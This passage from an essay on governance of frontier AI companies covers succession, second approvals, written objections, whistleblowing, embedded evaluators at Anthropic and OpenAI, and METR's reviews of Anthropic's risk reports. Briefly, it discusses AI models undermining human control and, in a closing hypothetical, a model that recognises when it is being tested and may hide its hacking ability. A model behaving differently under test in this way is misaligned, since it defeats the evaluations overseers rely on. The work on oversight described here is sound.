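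That protection depends on the colleague staying independent and in the job. A new chief executive at OpenAI would also inherit the power to appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who serve one-year terms, and could replace them all within a year. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 was another co-founder, so a dispute that led several founders to leave could change both decision-makers at once.

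A change of leader could also make a company safer. A founder may have ignored warnings for years, while a successor with less standing might have to listen to the safety staff because nobody would accept the successor's word alone. Companies run by powerful founders also tend to have more variable results, so an ordinary manager might avoid some of the worst decisions but would probably also pass up some of the boldest acts of restraint.

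To tell which of these had happened, outsiders would need to compare how long the company tested each model before and after the change, how many releases it delayed, how often it granted exceptions to its rules and how much computing power the safety teams received. A fall in testing time would give the directors a reason to ask why, but it would not prove that the new leader was careless, since better tools can make tests faster. If a successor to Amodei ended Anthropic's pause on general releases, outsiders without such records would struggle to tell whether the danger had passed or the new leader was just less worried about it.

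## Proposals for moving judgment from persons to offices

A pause that depends on one chief executive's worries can end when that person leaves. For a safety decision to outlast a leader, it has to belong to an office, with rules on who holds the office, what evidence that person must see and who can overrule them. Weber called this change routinization. Most proposals for achieving it are borrowed from ordinary companies, hospitals, banks and governments, and most of the evidence for them comes from those places too.

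### A separate board chair

A chief executive who also chairs the board controls the meetings where directors are supposed to check the chief executive's power. A separate chair can call the directors together without the chief executive, question staff directly and decide how long the safety team gets to speak.

Splitting the jobs of chief executive and board chair does not seem to make companies more profitable. Dan Dalton and colleagues pooled 31 studies in 1998 and found almost no link between a split and financial performance. In 2013, Ryan Krause and Matthew Semadeni found that a split helped companies that had been doing badly and hurt those doing well. Neither paper measured danger to outsiders. Tuggle and colleagues' study of boardroom transcripts is more relevant because it concerns how directors talk about risk.

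A leader can agree to a separate board chair and still give up little power. Anthropic's chair is Dario Amodei's sister, who works under him as president. OpenAI's chair in 2023 was Altman's ally Greg Brockman. Requiring the chair to be independent would help at both companies, but it would do less at Meta, where Zuckerberg could replace any chair who seriously used the position's powers.

### Emergency and planned succession

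When Jim Cantalupo, the chief executive of McDonald's, died suddenly in April 2004, the board named his successor within hours. Bruce Behn and colleagues found that, among companies whose chief executives had died, those that took longer to name a successor tended to do worse afterwards, though companies already in trouble may also find it harder to choose.

A frontier AI company's emergency plan should name a deputy, say who can declare the chief executive unable to act, and list which powers then pass to the deputy. These powers need not all pass at once. For example, the deputy could have full power to stop a training run immediately, but no power to approve a major release until the board confirms the appointment.

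A leader can defeat such a plan most simply by neglecting it, for example by naming a deputy nobody would follow or leaving the list unchanged after the people on it have resigned. An annual rehearsal in front of the directors would expose both problems.

### A second approval for releases

A required second approval keeps one person's mistake from being enough to release a dangerous model, but only if the two people judge independently.

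Hospitals show how easily that independence disappears. Many require two nurses to check a child's medicine. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital and reported in 2021 that the nurses nearly always did the required second check. But the second nurse rarely worked out the dose alone. Usually the first nurse had already told the second what to expect, and these checks prevented no more errors than a single nurse did.

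At an AI company, the equivalent would be a second approver who reads the chief executive's recommendation before the test results. Reading the results first takes no extra work. The approver should also write down an estimate of the risk before any discussion, and should report to a board committee that alone can dismiss them. Without that protection, a determined leader would appoint a friend, or allow the approver one evening to read 200 pages. The leader could also divide a major release into several updates, each too small to need a second approval.

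### Written answers to objections

In the British government, the most senior civil servant in a department must object if a minister's proposed spending would be improper, unworkable or poor value, and can refuse to proceed until the minister gives a written order. The government normally publishes the order, and the minister takes responsibility for the decision. In June 2015, Richard Heaton of the Cabinet Office objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Two ministers ordered him to pay it, and the charity closed in August, days after receiving the money.

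The objection did not stop the payment, but it made clear who had made the decision and what they had known. An AI company could use the same procedure. If a safety lead objected to a release, the release would wait until the chief executive had replied in writing, and the board would receive both the objection and the reply. This would mainly address warnings that are softened before they reach a leader or that the leader hears and ignores.

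A chief executive could get round the rule by answering every objection with "we have considered your concerns". Requiring each answer to name the evidence that outweighed the objection would make this harder. Staff may also stop objecting if it damages their careers, and the record will then look as if everyone agreed.

### Staff on the board

In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, employees' representatives must hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. The employees' representatives could tell the board about problems that managers had left out of their reports.

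Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that stopped requiring newly formed German stock corporations to give staff a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. They found that the requirement had increased investment and had no clear effect on profits, contrary to critics' predictions of economic harm. The evidence on catching wrongdoing is less encouraging, since employees' representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was cheating on emissions tests.

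Staff representation might even strengthen a dominant leader. Almost all of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023, so directors they had elected would probably have voted against dismissing him. Employees who own shares also gain from a profitable release. If only the safety staff could vote for one of the directors, they would choose a more sceptical candidate, but the chief executive would still influence who worked on safety.

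### Protection for whistleblowers

Someone who can't persuade anyone inside the company of a danger may need to tell an outsider. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, whereas many dangers from AI involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. California's SB 53 now bans retaliation against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has done nothing illegal.

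Formal protections for employees who report wrongdoing often fail. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seemed to work better. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the law often entitles them to part of what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Such rewards are hard to copy for AI safety because the government recovers no money from a warning about an accident that has not happened.

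A company can also give another reason for dismissing a whistleblower, such as mishandling confidential information, and sometimes that reason is true. Outsiders cannot tell whether the stated reasons were true for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. An independent body that could see both sides' evidence would help honest employers as well as honest employees.

### "Who Can Say No?"

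The most complete recent proposal is *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control of AI by giving it away, one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want every company that builds, funds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is accountable if it goes ahead?
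2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they think it is wrong?
3. What should happen once AI is building new AI too quickly for people to review the work?

An acceptable answer needs a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop, one that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything can admit it.

The first of the three proposed measures is a named owner for every important decision. Before anyone acts, a record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed. The rule would extend well beyond releases, because by the time a model is ready, hundreds of smaller choices, such as deciding that an incident was minor, may have made its release almost inevitable.

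A supervisor would work inside each company with the same access as an employee and the authority to halt a short list of actions, including training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of ability, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. All the companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company could punish its supervisor by withholding money. Disagreements would go to a named executive, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

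The third measure is a published comparison of how long a model took to build with how long an independent team needed to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, and its only review team needs six months to check each one. After two years the company has built six models and the team has finished checking three. A second team would clear the backlog. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt". They don't think checking must always be faster than building, but they want a rule, published in advance, about which checks must be complete before the next step.

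A company could publish its own answers and figures immediately. It would have to sign a contract to give an outsider the power to stop it, and only a law could bind companies that refuse to sign. For now, the four researchers ask only for publication, which would not prevent any release.

They show that several theories of accountability and organisation point towards similar arrangements, but acknowledge, "None of these theories establishes that the proposed measures will work." Their list of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, shows that people often invent such checks, but not how often the checks succeed. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

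They expect companies to try to weaken the measures. A company could start the building clock late, or write the list of actions so that it leaves out everything the company plans to do. A supervisor may also hesitate. Switzerland's financial regulator used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

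Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted part of this idea by letting outside evaluators work on their premises. One reason is that testing a finished model catches some dangers too late. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work with company equipment (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions.

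A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what staff say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
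| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to one run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

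In September, Altman had promised access like an employee's. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in 2027.

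None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. At OpenAI, Transluce has an indirect route, because it will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee would then have evidence that had not passed through the chief executive. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, but it depends on the directors acting on the findings.

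Some critics doubt that evaluators can be a real check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is small, some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors also need precise claims to check, and AI companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could clearly prove false.

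### What METR's reviews of Anthropic added

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what outsiders can contribute even with little access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, before METR's team had its new access. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

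Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters for the next release because good safeguards might also work on a stronger model, whereas an argument from limited ability gets weaker with every improvement.

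They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR (2026) had been similarly critical in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI could automate research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model and counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

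METR published the results of closer access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping its competitors. Having to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's is an improvement, but readers still cannot check the redacted evidence themselves.

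In all these reviews METR accepted Anthropic's overall verdict and criticised the reasons for it. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR found that the risk was high and Anthropic wanted to go ahead.

### Speed, blame and deference

Rules that require two people to approve starting something can still let one person stop it. Most emergencies at an AI company call for stopping something, so the usual complaint that such rules slow people down in an emergency applies mainly to urgent releases, such as giving defenders a model that can find a security flaw before criminals do. Deputies can prevent much of that delay. If each of two approvers has an independent 90% chance of being reachable within an hour, both are reachable 81% of the time. If each also has an equally reachable deputy who can approve instead, someone can be reached for both approvals 98% of the time.

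Leaders also want to change the rules as they learn. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the change was necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but as Stelling and colleagues note, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. Delaying each change by a month would at least prevent a leader from rewriting a rule to suit a release planned for the following week.

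Committees create a different problem, since ten people can approve something without any of them feeling responsible. Naming an owner fixes this, but can make people too defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. The paper would therefore judge a decision by the evidence available when it was made, even if it turned out badly.

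The hardest objection to answer is that a formal body can defer to a leader as much as an informal one. The nurses' double checks show how easily this happens. Appointing someone to disagree is only a partial remedy. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups produced more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A company would do better to find people who already have doubts and make them hard to dismiss. Even if they usually give way, a formal record makes it possible to see how often, and private conversations leave no such record.

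### A release without a chief executive

Imagine a company whose chief executive also chairs the board and has the final say on releases. On Monday she schedules a new model for release on Friday. On Tuesday the safety lead objects that the model seems to recognise when it is being tested, so the test results may understate its ability to hack. The chief executive promises to think about it, but on Wednesday a car accident leaves her unconscious.

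Under the existing rules, nobody knows whether she has approved the release. The head of product considers Monday's instruction final. The safety lead believes she was reconsidering, but has only a conversation as evidence. She never named a deputy, and the directors, who have lost their chair, cannot meet until the weekend. Staff who admire her want to finish what she started. On Friday the model goes out because nobody with authority has stopped it. In practice the head of product has decided, although no rule gave him that power.

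The same week goes differently at a company that has adopted the measures.

| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The chief executive signs, but a release also needs the signature of a risk officer who reports to the board | Nobody yet |
| Tuesday | The safety lead objects in writing, which puts the release on hold until the chief executive answers | Nobody yet |
| Wednesday | The independent chair puts the emergency plan into effect, and the finance chief becomes acting chief executive | The acting chief executive can stop the release but not yet approve it |
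| Friday | The board confirms the appointment; the risk officer asks for new tests, and the embedded evaluators help to design them | The acting chief executive and the risk officer, who must both agree |
| The following Thursday | The new tests find a serious hacking ability, and the risk officer refuses to sign | The risk officer's refusal holds, unless the board overrules it in writing |

If the new tests had found nothing, the company would have lost about a week of sales. The measures could still fail. The acting chief executive might tell the directors that their injured colleague would have wanted the release, and out of loyalty to her they might overrule the risk officer. They would have to put their names to that decision, and an outside supervisor with the power to stop releases could still block it. When the chief executive returns two months later, she can argue for the model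 as forcefully as she likes, but she still needs the second signature.
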